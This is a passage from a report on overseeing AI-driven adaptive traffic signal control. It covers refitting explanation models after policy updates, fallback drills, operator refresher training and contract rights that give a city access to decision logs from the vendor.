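An operator who had learned that the signal switches at about 24 cars would now mistake a normal switch at 9 for a fault. Engineers should recalculate such switching points and repeat the faithfulness tests. They also need to refit any decision tree or short rule that imitates the network, because the old one would still explain the previous policy.

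Performance tests also need repeating for every movement. In simulations by Kwesiga and colleagues, the policy with more varied training did about as well overall on pattern A as the policy trained on A alone, but its advantage over actuated control on the westbound left turn was smaller (18.5% compared with 23.1%).

### Fallback drills and refresher training

FHWA warns agencies not to treat adaptive control as "set and forget" and advises them to keep good, up-to-date backup plans. Its 2013 validation guidance also recommends testing what the signals do when a component fails, because some adaptive systems can get stuck in one phase.

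A reasonable way to apply this advice is to run a fallback drill every three months and after each major software change. An operator suspends adaptive control for a group of junctions at a quiet hour, and staff check that the right plan starts, that the screen shows the true mode and that the junctions return to adaptive control properly. They should also simulate a lost communications link, since suspending control by hand doesn't test the automatic response.

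Drills also let operators practice the broader interventions they rarely need. If only 4 of the 60 overrides in the invented month suspended a whole group, at least half of a team of eight operators did not suspend one that month.

Refresher training can be short if it focuses on what has changed. Before a new version goes live, operators could work through ten saved cases where it behaves differently and a few recent mistakes from the override log. Each exercise should include some sound decisions, or operators may learn to override everything. New staff need the full course, and someone other than the vendor should be able to teach it.

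### Contract rights to logs

These reviews are impossible if the vendor holds the records and won't release them. LTRC, a transport research centre in Louisiana, found that most US state transport agencies will buy AI from vendors rather than build it, so procurement is an important way to govern it. The National Operations Center of Excellence's *AI for TSMO Peer Exchange Report* describes a May 2026 meeting in Sacramento where 20 transport agencies and partner organisations discussed how to pay for, contract for, govern and staff AI in traffic operations.

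A pilot contract should give the city these rights:

- access to the inputs, phase scores, blocked phases, final decision and software version for every decision, in a format that other software can read
- notice before any update, with time to test it and the right to refuse it or return to the previous version
- a working copy of each past version, so that engineers can replay an incident with the policy that was running at the time
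- continued access to the records after the contract ends.

Storage costs are a weak reason to refuse to record every decision. If 500 junctions each make one decision every five seconds, they produce about 8.6 million records a day. The EU's AI Act sets a minimum of six months for keeping records from high-risk systems. If each record takes a kilobyte, six months of them would take up about 1.6 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive.

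The city should secure these rights before it accepts the system. Benekohal and Armstrong record several rounds of feedback to the vendor in Champaign, and the university accepted the system only on the day the vendor finished its final adjustments. After acceptance, a city has less leverage over a vendor that is slow to hand over logs.
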